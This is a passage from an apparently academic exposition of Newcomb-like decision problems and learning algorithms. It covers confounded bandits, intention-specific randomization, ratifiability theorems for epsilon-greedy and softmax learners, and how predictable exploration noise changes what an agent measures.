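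Stern considers a reply that two-boxers could give: a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the problem, and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. People in Newcomb's problem should then be confident that they are not making a genuine choice, but should decide as if they were. This may be defensible as advice, but it does not help an agent learn the effects of its actions from its own record. The record consists of choices the agent actually made, and these remain confounded if the predictor foresaw them.

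### Two ways in which independence can fail

Even when a choice is an intervention, the agent may have reason to treat it as evidence about things the choice does not cause. Stern explains why with two weather forecasters. One gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai. The other gives 40% for each. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so you put the chance of bad air at 60%. Then it rains in New Orleans. This makes the first forecaster more credible, so your probability for bad air should rise to about 67%, although conditions in the two cities are unconnected.

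An agent that is uncertain about its own tendencies can be in the same position. In Schwarz's example, the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, it has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of a particular outcome. Under the other, both chances are 10%. Under each hypothesis, the intervention and the outcome are independent. But if the agent intervenes to smoke, it should raise its probability for the outcome from 50% to 82%, because its choice is evidence for the first hypothesis. An agent that chose on this basis would be acting on a spurious correlation.

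Stern proposes to fix this by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. If each option has the same chance under every hypothesis, the choice is not evidence for one hypothesis over another, and the correlation disappears. One version of the restriction requires the agent to be certain of these chances, and a stricter version requires all options to have equal chances. Stern leaves open whether real choices are like this, but a toss of a coin with known odds certainly is. In Schwarz's example, an agent that tossed a fair coin would keep its probability for the outcome at 50% whichever way the coin landed.

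Random choice does not prevent the other failure, which arises when the agent already knows something about the result. Stern's example is a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better when the cause is smoking than when it is a genetic condition. If she then took up smoking, that would be evidence against the genetic condition, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

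Oracles are rare, but an experimenter can make the same mistake by selecting data by outcome. Suppose the agent in the two-box bandit chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the predictor fills the box half the time. One-boxing pays 0 or 10, and two-boxing pays 5 or 15. If the agent discards the rounds in which it earned nothing, both actions average 10 in the remaining rounds. Those rounds don't show the true act effect of 5, even though every choice was a valid intervention.

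### Does the correlation itself count as causation?

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes a different idea of causation from the one the argument starts with. On Price's view, we cannot understand causation apart from its role in guiding choice, because beliefs about what causes what are, by definition, beliefs that constrain what an agent should expect if it acts one way or another. On this view, Newcomb's problem is a case in which causation itself is strange, rather than one in which an action is evidence for an outcome it does not cause. Price recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of the problem and sides with two-boxers in more realistic ones.

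Under this proposal, one-boxing's lead of 3 in the agent's record might count as a causal effect. But if somebody overrides the agent's choice after the predictor has filled the box, one-boxing would still lose the agent 5. An agent may need to know either number. In that problem the 3 is also the policy effect. So the argument is right that foreseen choices do not reveal the act effect, but they can still reveal something else the agent wants to know, such as the policy effect.

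### Conditioning on one's own inclination

An agent can sometimes recover the act effect without a coin, if it knows what the predictor knew. Suppose that before each round the agent feels inclined towards one of the two actions, half the time towards each. The predictor detects the inclination and fills the box if it is towards one-boxing. The agent then follows its inclination in nine rounds out of ten and departs from it in the tenth for reasons that the predictor cannot detect. The rounds sort as follows:

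| Rounds | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to one-box | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Inclined to two-box | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All rounds together | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Within each kind of round, the box's contents are fixed, so comparing one-boxing with two-boxing gives the act effect. The combined averages favour one-boxing only because most one-boxing happens when the box is full. A doctor uses the same method when comparing treatments among patients of the same age.

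Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the idea that an agent might feel a tell-tale sensation. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used it to argue that evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires, so his argument does not need an actual sensation. On that assumption, people who know their own beliefs and desires already have all the evidence about the box that their choice could give them. Jeffrey applied the idea to the beliefs and desires a person has at the end of deliberation.

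Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never get that far. In his model, an undecided person keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently looks better. The surer they become of what they will do, the less they can learn about the prediction from their act. With Newcomb's sums, one-boxing looks better only if the million is over 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million. Someone who drifts towards one-boxing eventually reaches a point where the difference is exactly 0.1 points. Beyond that point, two-boxing would look better, so they stop there, almost but never completely certain that they will one-box.

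Huttegger avoids this result by assuming instead that the correlation between act and prediction fades as people learn about their own inclinations, even if they remain undecided. Deliberation then leads to two-boxing. He accepts that evidential and causal decision theory still conflict for people who expect not to be fully effective as agents.

These models describe what an agent would believe after thinking. Whether the belief is correct depends on how the predictor works. Stern describes a predictor that considers both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow through. Suppose this predictor foresees the final action perfectly. Among the rounds in which the agent felt inclined to one-box, it would earn 10 when it one-boxed and 5 when it changed its mind and two-boxed. One-boxing would therefore seem better by 5, the reverse of the act effect.

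### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), turned the use of inclinations into a learning method. They imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has discovered that two things predict which machine a gambler will pick: whether the gambler is drunk, and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Each is the case half the time, independently of the other. The gamblers do not know that these things influence them. The machines detect who is drunk and set their chances of paying out accordingly:

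| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's natural choice | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Government inspectors test this by recruiting gamblers and sending each to a random machine. All four situations are equally likely, so M1 pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, as does M2, and the casino passes. But gamblers who choose for themselves always get the worse machine, and they win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time.

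Bareinboim and colleagues then ran four standard bandit algorithms in a simulation of the casino. None did better than choosing at random, however long it played. These algorithms estimate each machine's average payout, and the two averages are equal, so there is no better machine to find.

The gambler's intention provides the missing information. A gambler who is about to play M1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. M1 pays out 10% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, an average of 15%, while M2 pays out 50% and 40%, an average of 45%. When the gambler is about to play M2, M2 pays out 15% of the time on average and M1 pays out 45%. Even without knowing why, a gambler therefore wins 45% of the time by always doing the opposite of what they intended.

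In the notation of potential outcomes, a standard experiment compares E[Y(M1)] with E[Y(M2)], where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Bareinboim and colleagues compare E[Y(M1) | intended M1] with E[Y(M2) | intended M1], and do the same for people who intended M2. With only two machines, we can even calculate the answer from results that the inspectors and an observer on the casino floor already have. Half of the people whom the inspectors send to M2 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. If the other half win with probability x, then

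0.30 = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · x

so x = 0.45. Neither study reveals this alone. The inspectors' study averages over intentions, and observation of the floor only ever shows people doing what they intended.

With more than two options, this calculation generally does not work, and the agent has to experiment. *Intention-specific randomization* interrupts the agent just before it acts, records what it was about to do, and then chooses the action at random. The analyst then compares actions separately for each intention. This produces the table of inclinations from the two-box problem without waiting for the agent to change its mind.

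The paper's algorithm adapts *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one rate from each range, and plays the machine with the higher draw. The causal version keeps separate ranges for each intention. It starts with the results of people who followed their intentions, so it only has to learn what happens to those who go against them. It also favours the machine that currently looks better for the given intention.

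Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured *regret*, here the expected number of wins a player loses by not always choosing the better machine for the actual situation. Ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of about 150, as expected for a player who wins 30% of the time and could win 45%. An algorithm that took the intention into account but had no head start had a regret of 11, and the full causal version had 0.9.

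In a second simulation, M1 looked better when gamblers chose for themselves, with wins 40% of the time against 15% on M2, but M2 looked slightly better under random assignment, with 37.5% against 35% on M1. Gamblers again did best by playing the machine they had not intended to play, winning 60% of the time if they had intended M1 and 30% if they had intended M2. The average regrets were 84, 13 and 5.

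### When intentions are hard to use

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) uses the example of a driver who turns the steering wheel and a computer in the wheel that can change the direction before the car responds. The method assumes that the computer senses the driver's decision accurately and that road conditions stay the same while it intervenes. Sequences of decisions add a difficulty. If the computer overrides the driver's turn signal, the driver's next decision about the wheel is a response to the changed signal, so we no longer observe what the driver would have decided without the override. Skalnes can still estimate how well a rule for overriding both decisions would do, but leaves open whether one can learn what a different pair of actions would have achieved for drivers who naturally chose a given pair.

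The method may also be impractical where it would be most useful. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object that overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often impossible or unethical. They study algorithms that recommend a treatment and then record which treatment the patient took. The patient's choice provides some information about their inclination, but only after the recommendation. Even then, a patient who takes the recommended treatment might have taken it anyway.

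Such information can mislead. In one example from Della Penna and colleagues, rich and healthy patients always take a treatment, poor and less healthy patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it, and it harms everybody. If there are enough rich patients, comparing people by the treatment they actually took will make the treatment look helpful. Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine several ways of learning, including one that ignores what patients did and evaluates only the recommendations. In simulations with data from a stroke trial, their two combined algorithms saved 8.9 and 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for ordinary Thompson sampling. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn and Jebara, 2018) extends the approach to cases in which the algorithm cannot observe which treatment the patient took and must infer it.

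Recording an intention can also change it. A gambler who notices that the machine they didn't intend to play keeps winning may start to feel drawn to it, or may name one machine in order to be given the other. The reported intention is then a weaker guide to whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. If it became unrelated to both, the two machines would pay out 30% whatever the gambler reported, and recording the intention would no longer help. We expect this to be less of a problem when an engineer can read a program's intended action before it acts, provided the program does not adapt to being overruled.

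Researchers have since developed the method into a more general theory. The 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning by Bareinboim and colleagues adds imagining what would have happened otherwise as a third activity, alongside seeing and doing. An example is the gambler's question of how the other machine would have paid. Ordinary experiments are generally not enough to answer such questions. The introduction describes policies that take the agent's intended action as an input, and the randomization needed to learn them. It also covers a trade-off between optimality and autonomy, and a planning algorithm to address it.

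### If the casino predicts the final choice

The 45% depends on the casino responding to what gamblers would naturally do. Its machines react to drink and lights, and their payout rates stay the same when gamblers go against their intentions. In the terms used for the car, going against the intention has an act effect of 30 percentage points when the machines are designed for people who follow it.

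If many gamblers adopted this rule, the casino would be paying out three times as much as before and would have a strong reason to update its predictions. Suppose it now predicts the final choice, sets the machine that it expects the gambler to play to 15%, and sets the other to 45%. If it predicts a share r of final choices correctly, whichever machine the gambler plays, the gambler wins with probability

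0.15r + 0.45(1 − r) = 0.45 − 0.30r

With perfect prediction this is 15%, the same as for people who follow their intentions. The act effect was 30 points, but once the casino has adapted, the policy effect of always going against the intention is zero. Reversing the decision once more would not help if the casino foresees that too. The gambler is then much like the man in the puzzle *Death in Damascus*, who wants to be in whichever city Death does not expect. A gambler who decides by a coin toss that the casino cannot foresee would still win 30% of the time, so the inspectors would find that the casino complies with the law.

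## Where trial-and-error learners end up when others know their policy

Learning from an agent's intentions requires someone to record them and sometimes override them. Most learning programs simply estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and correct the estimates as rewards come in. In the two-box bandit, such a program can settle only on two-boxing. This follows from a general theorem by Bell and colleagues about where these programs can settle. Bell and colleagues also found problems in which the programs never settle.

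### How the programs choose

A Newcomblike decision process has a finite set of situations, called *states*, and a finite set of actions. The *action value* of an action a in a state is the total reward expected from taking a there and then following the policy π, while others respond to π. Later rewards count for less in this total. In a bandit, which has only one state, the action value is R(a,π).

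The program does not know the action values, so it keeps an estimate Q(a) of each. After taking a and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) · old Q(a) + α · r

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a reward of r = 10 raises an estimate of 8 to 8.2. If there are several states, the program also adds its discounted estimate of the next state's value to r.

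Programs commonly use one of two rules to turn estimates into a policy. An *epsilon-greedy* program takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. A *softmax* program chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is the *temperature*. If there are two actions and their estimates differ by 1, the program chooses the higher one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% of the time at 0.1. Designers usually lower ε or T over time so that the program explores less as it learns.

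### Why a settled policy must be ratifiable

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take is best when others expect that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a program meets two conditions, its policy can converge only to a ratifiable one. First, the program must become greedy, meaning that the probability of its taking an action with nearly the highest estimated value approaches 1. Second, if its policy converges, its estimates must approach the true action values under the policy it converges to.

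To see why, suppose a program settled on a policy that sometimes takes a, although b yields 1 more reward when others expect that policy. Accurate estimates would eventually put b well above a. A greedy program would then stop choosing a, so it could not have settled on that policy. Standard update rules such as Q-learning make the estimates accurate in this sense if the program keeps exploring every action, its learning rate falls at a suitable speed, and others' responses change continuously with the policy.

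In the two-box bandit, two-boxing yields a reward 5 higher than one-boxing under any policy, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. The program estimates every action value correctly but still receives 5 per round instead of 10.

A program that stops exploring can settle on more policies. Suppose it two-boxes at first and earns 5 a round, then switches to one-boxing and earns 10. If it never tries two-boxing again, its estimates stay at 5 and 10 and it keeps one-boxing, even though two-boxing once more would have earned it 15. Bell and colleagues prove that a program whose estimates are accurate only for the actions it keeps taking can converge only to a *weakly ratifiable* policy, in which all the actions it takes have the same value. Any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable. A program that stops exploring can therefore settle on one-boxing, but in other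 problems it could just as easily settle on a bad action.

Some optimal policies fail even the weak test. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability x. The second action gives a reward of −100(x − ½)², and the first always gives 1 more than that. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and averages a reward of about 0.5 a round. But a program that keeps exploring will always find the first action better by 1, so it can settle only on taking that action every time, which gives a reward of −24 a round.

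If others' responses change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists. Holding others' responses to some policy π fixed leaves an ordinary learning problem, which has at least one optimal policy. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some π is optimal when others' responses to that same π are held fixed. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy.

There may also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each choose a or b. The agent gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is ratifiable too, but earns only 2/3 a round on average. In a symmetric game like this, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a *Nash equilibrium*, in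 which neither player could gain by changing only their own policy. An explorer who has settled on b will therefore find no evidence that a would be better for both.

### Death in Damascus

In a puzzle that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has predicted where he will be and will wait there. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows only the man's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the man does. The man gets 10 if he avoids Death and 0 otherwise.

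If he goes to Damascus with probability p, his expected reward is 10(1 − p) in Damascus and 10p in Aleppo. These are equal only at p = ½, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 5, whereas always going to the same city gets him 0. Unlike in the two-box bandit, the act effect and the policy effect do not conflict here, and a learner that settles will do well.

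But an epsilon-greedy program with a small ε cannot settle, because it never gives both cities the same probability. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually in Damascus, and the occasional trip to Aleppo gives a reward of 10. Its estimate for Aleppo rises until the program favours Aleppo. Then the same happens in reverse.

Softmax programs can choose both cities equally often, but in some problems they don't settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed such a problem, the Repellor Problem, which has three actions. Its only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. Near that policy, the action the program already takes most often has the highest reward. For example, if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The program learns that the first action is best and takes it more often, so the probabilities move further from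 equal.

When any action's probability falls below a quarter, each action's reward becomes the probability of the next action in a cycle, so the action the program mostly takes is never the one with the highest reward. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax program whose temperature falls towards zero almost surely never settles on a policy here, provided that it keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every action. The program loses a lot of reward as a result, since equal probabilities give about 2.03 a round and no policy with an action below a quarter gives more than 1/3.

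Game theorists had found a similar pattern in *fictitious play*, in which players respond to what their opponents have done so far. As Bell and colleagues recount, fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge at all. It does converge in two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### How often each action occurs in the long run

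A program that never settles on a policy may still take each action in a stable share of rounds. Bell and colleagues prove that, in bandit problems, these shares must meet three conditions. They assume that the program puts nearly all its probability on one action at a time, as an epsilon-greedy program does once its exploration rate ε is small, and that ε falls to zero.

- Actions with positive shares must all pay the same when the program takes them nearly every time.
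- If more than one action has a positive share, then while the program favours any one of them, some other action must pay at least as much. Otherwise the program could get stuck on its favourite for good.
- An action that the program tries for ever, but in a share of rounds that falls to zero, must either pay no more than some frequent action while the program favours that action, or pay less than the frequent actions once it becomes the favourite. This condition assumes that nearly all the trials take place while the program favours a frequent action.

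In Death in Damascus, these conditions allow an epsilon-greedy program to spend half its days in each city, as the best policy does, but the program earns much less. At ε = 0.01, it goes to its current favourite city with probability 99%, and Death also goes to that city with probability 99%. The program therefore earns about 0.2 a round, while the best policy earns 5.

In the two-box bandit, a program that learns by trial and error can keep one-boxing in most rounds. Suppose an epsilon-greedy program estimates each action by the average of all its past rewards, and has mostly one-boxed so far. Its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. When it tries two-boxing it gets 15, and if this raises the average for two-boxing above that for one-boxing, the program switches to two-boxing. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, the next round of two-boxing pays 5, and the average falls again,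 so the program goes back to one-boxing. One reward of 15 and one of 5 average 10, so this can continue indefinitely, with two-boxing in only about 2% of rounds if ε is 0.01. Because the program's policy never converges, the theorem does not imply that it ends up two-boxing, and it earns nearly 10 a round.

The result depends on how the program starts. If it has mostly two-boxed, its occasional one-boxing almost always pays 0, so it generally keeps two-boxing.

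### The experiments

Bell and colleagues tested softmax programs on a version of Death in Damascus in which the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo is 5 instead of 0. If a program goes to Aleppo with probability p, the expected reward is 10p in Damascus and 10 − 5p in Aleppo. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. Its expected reward is about 6.67, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo.

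They set the temperature in round n to 1/nᶜ, so a larger c means faster cooling. A run counted as a success if the program's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, a threshold that separates the mixed policy from always going to Aleppo. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of c in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each value in finer steps between 0.5 and 0.55. The program reliably found the mixed policy when cooling was slow enough. The success rate bent sharply at c = 0.5, consistently across repeated experiments. This may be because the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When c is above 0.5, the temperature falls faster than that, so chance differences between the estimates increasingly decide what the program does.

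The other experiments used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the program does. A win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax programs with slow cooling do not settle in this game. They also believe that epsilon-greedy programs do not even reach stable shares of rock, paper and scissors, but they have proved neither claim. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the program cycled through the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the one before. Five softmax runs also fitted the conjecture.

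Settling would leave the learner worse off, because the only ratifiable policy has the lowest average payoff of any policy in this game. That policy plays each move a third of the time, so it wins a third of the rounds and loses a third, for an average of (1 − 10)/3 = −3. A program that always played rock would draw every round and average 0. An epsilon-greedy program with ε = 0.01 also draws nearly every round and averages about −0.09, whichever move it currently favours.

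In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the player's policy, playing each move with equal probability is optimal, and Bell and colleagues report that some programs of this kind learn to do so. Whether a learner benefits from reaching a ratifiable policy therefore depends on the problem, and the learner cannot tell from its own estimates which sort of problem it faces.

### Learners that come to one-box

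The same learning rule leads to a different choice if the program keeps an estimate for each policy instead of each action. Suppose it chooses between "always one-box" and "always two-box", and follows its choice long enough for the predictor to respond. Its estimates will approach 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so it will learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb's problem used policy estimates like these.

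In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) model learning as evolution in a population whose members are randomly matched with predictors who can observe their type. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected payoffs, and so one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favours the one-boxers, and Albert and Heiner show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. The predictors respond to a person's type before that person acts, so selection between types is selection between policies.

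Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that repeats whatever actions were followed by high rewards in similar problems, a principle psychologists call the *law of effect*. He shows that the agent learns to follow evidential decision theory, and describes the proof as trivial. The average reward after an action estimates the expected reward given that one takes it, which is how evidential decision theory ranks actions. Against the predictor that foresees actions with 90% accuracy, the averages are 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. In an early experiment with a similar result, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and found that they reached the solution with the highest expected utility.

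Oesterheld and three others also proved the theorem that leads to two-boxing, and the two results are compatible. When the predictor knows only the policy, someone who already knows that policy learns nothing about the box from a single action. One-boxing then has the lower expected reward, so even evidential decision theory favours two-boxing as an act. Applied to policies instead, it favours always one-boxing. A learner's eventual behaviour depends on what the predictor responds to and on whether the learner estimates the value of acts or of policies.

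Policies are harder to evaluate, since each needs its own trial. An agent that already understands the problem can calculate their values instead. Aryal and colleagues gave an infra-Bayesian agent, which ranks policies by their worst-case value, the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn. With $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one, it one-boxed whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. Bell and colleagues suggest training a program to predict any policy's value from its description, so that trials of some policies would help it estimate the value of others, but they do not know how practical this would be.

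### Learners that adjust the policy directly

Bell and colleagues left open what happens to *policy-gradient* learners, which do not choose actions by their estimated values. They keep changing the policy by small steps in whatever direction seems to increase its expected reward. In the two-box bandit, the loss from the open box and the gain from the predictor's response add up to

dV/dp = −5 + 10 = 5

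where p is the probability of one-boxing. An ordinary policy-gradient method increases the probability of actions that were followed by more reward than usual under the current policy. This captures only the −5, so the method moves towards two-boxing just as the other learners do.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested trial-and-error learners in environments that simulate the agent. In one of them, the agent sees a button in a quarter of the rounds and gets 1 for pushing it or −1 for not pushing it. In the other rounds there is no button, and the agent gets −1 if the simulation shows it would have pushed one, and 1 if not. Never pushing earns 0.5 a round on average, and always pushing earns −0.5.

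After 100,000 steps, all four standard algorithms had a negative average reward. The value-based algorithms, Q and DQN, averaged −0.45 and −0.47, and the policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. In rounds with a button, an agent can see only that pushing it increases the reward by 2. The penalty comes in other rounds, where the agent's actual action makes no difference.

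A policy-gradient learner can find the best policy if it also measures how others respond. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that change with the policy in use. Earlier algorithms repeatedly retrained the agent for the environment its last policy had created, aiming for a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best in the environment it brings about, much like a ratifiable policy. Such a policy can remain a fixed distance from the best one. Chen and Huang's algorithm instead tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and estimates the full gradient from the difference in results. In the two-box bandit, the full gradient would be the 5 instead of the −5.

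They prove that their algorithm gets as close as desired to the best policy in a reasonable number of steps, and it also did better than existing algorithms in their experiments. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly, that every state comes up often enough, and that the algorithm gets a bonus for random behaviour that is large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Because the algorithm maximizes this bonus along with the reward, the bonus can change which policy is best. If we added 5 times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) to the reward in the two-box bandit, the best policy would one-box only 73% of the time.

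### Is ratifiability a requirement of rationality?

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability into evidential decision theory to stop it from recommending one-boxing. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. If you have decided to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, you expect it to contain the million, but taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more. Only a decision to take both boxes is therefore ratifiable. Jeffrey's test depends on distinguishing deciding from acting. In Bell and colleagues' model, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the act.

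Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, gives a reason to require that an act pass the test. Without this requirement, a theory could allow you to choose an act even though you know, when you choose, that another is guaranteed to be better. But he is not sure that the requirement holds in every case. In Death in Damascus, neither city passes if the man must simply pick one. Tossing a coin passes if Death cannot predict how it will land, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Schwarz imagines a Death who always foresees how a man's indecision will end, but foresees only 60% of firm decisions. A man who stays undecided is then certain to die, while a firm decision for either city gives him a 40% chance of survival. Yet neither firm decision is ratifiable, because the other city would have given him a 60% chance. Schwarz is tempted to say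 that the man should pick a city anyway.

In Schwarz's other example, one option passes the test but looks terrible. You can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus and finds you in the city he predicted, he will do something mildly unpleasant to you. If he predicted Homs, he will release poison gas in Aleppo and Damascus. If you go to Homs, another god will torture you, whatever Dionysos predicted.

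| Your choice | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable. If you decide to go there, Dionysos has probably foreseen it, and torture is better than gas. Schwarz notes that one could defend this choice exactly as people defend two-boxing, by saying that the gas is already in place and you are making the best of it. He does not decide whether to accept the conclusion.

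The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied that we should compare how much each choice improves on the alternative, assuming we make that choice. Someone who goes to Aleppo, as predicted, gets −1 and would have got −10 in Homs, a gain of 9. Someone who goes to Homs gets −20 and would have got −25 in Aleppo, a gain of 5. So Gallow would go to Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas counted −30 instead of −25, the gain from Homs would be 10, and he would go there. This rule still recommends two-boxing, because someone who two-boxes gains 5 by doing so, while someone who one-boxes loses 5. Jack Spencer objects that in some cases the rule forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than every alternative.

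Others disagree about what deliberation should produce when no option passes. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce think deliberation can rationally end with a probability for each option, though only Arntzenius thinks an agent's future regret counts against an option. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reply that deliberation should settle on something to do. A theory whose advice never shifts during deliberation would avoid the problem. But Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of this kind can keep Leonard Savage's principle that you should prefer an option now if you would prefer it whether or not some event occurs.

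Spencer and Ian Wells think causal decision theory does especially badly when there is also a safe option. Suppose the man in Damascus could hide at home for a guaranteed reward of 4. If he considers Death equally likely to be in either city, he expects 5 from choosing one of them, so the theory seems to favour taking the risk, even against a Death who is never wrong. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that this follows only if the man is neutral about risk. A learner that goes by its past rewards would learn to stay at home even if it were neutral about risk, because against a Death who foresees every action it would have received 0 in each city and 4 at home.

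These disputes are about what someone should do once the prediction has been made. A company decides how to train its cars before other drivers have learned what to expect from them, so its decision can still change those expectations. A causal decision theorist could therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still advise the company against using a learner that settles only on ratifiable policies.

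## Exploration noise that others can foresee

In the two-box bandit, programs that learn by trial and error settle on two-boxing because the predictor knows how often they explore but not when. If the predictor could foresee every exploratory action, the same programs would settle on one-boxing. What an agent learns from exploring therefore depends on where its random choices come from and who can foresee them.

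### Sources of randomness

Some devices produce random numbers from physical noise, such as small fluctuations in a circuit's voltage. Nobody can calculate such a number before the device produces it. But if an agent draws a month's worth of numbers in advance and keeps them in a file, anyone who can read the file can find out when the agent will explore.

Most software instead uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a formula that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone with the program and the seed can calculate the exploratory draws in advance. Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat an experiment exactly. If the generator is simple, an observer without the seed may be able to work out the rest of the sequence from the numbers so far. Cryptographers design generators that prevent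 this, but someone who has the seed can still predict their output. A sequence that is random to a rival company can therefore be completely predictable to an engineer at the company that wrote the program.

### When the predictor foresees some of the draws

Suppose the predictor in the two-box bandit foresees the agent's draw with probability q. In those rounds, it fills the closed box exactly when the agent is about to one-box. In all other rounds it knows only the policy, so it fills the box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. The average payoffs are then

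One-boxing: 10[q + (1 − q)p]

Two-boxing: 5 + 10(1 − q)p

Both contain the term 10(1 − q)p. When we subtract the first line from the second, this term cancels, and the measured advantage of two-boxing is 5 − 10q, whatever the value of p. For an agent that tosses a fair coin, the numbers are:

| Share of draws foreseen, q | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Measured advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
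| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 6.25 | 8.75 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 8.75 | 6.25 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

If the predictor foresees none of the draws, the agent measures the act effect, which is 5. If the predictor foresees all of them, the agent measures the policy effect of always two-boxing instead of always one-boxing, which is −5. If the predictor foresees only a fraction q of them, the agent measures a weighted average, (1 − q) · 5 + q · (−5), which is neither effect. At q = 1/2 this average is zero, so even a very long experiment would find no difference between the actions.

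The effects themselves do not depend on q. The act effect is still 5, and the policy's value is still 5 + 5p, because the box is full in a share p of the rounds whether or not the predictor foresees individual draws. But a learner that relies on its measurements will settle on two-boxing and earn 5 a round if q is below 1/2, or on one-boxing and earn 10 a round if q is above 1/2.

The point at which the sign changes depends on the amounts in the boxes. With $1,000 in one box and $1 million or nothing in the other, the measured advantage of two-boxing is 1,000 − 1,000,000q, so it becomes negative once the predictor foresees more than one draw in a thousand. At that threshold, the predictor guesses a fair coin correctly (1 + q)/2 = 50.05% of the time, which is also the accuracy above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff in Newcomb's problem.

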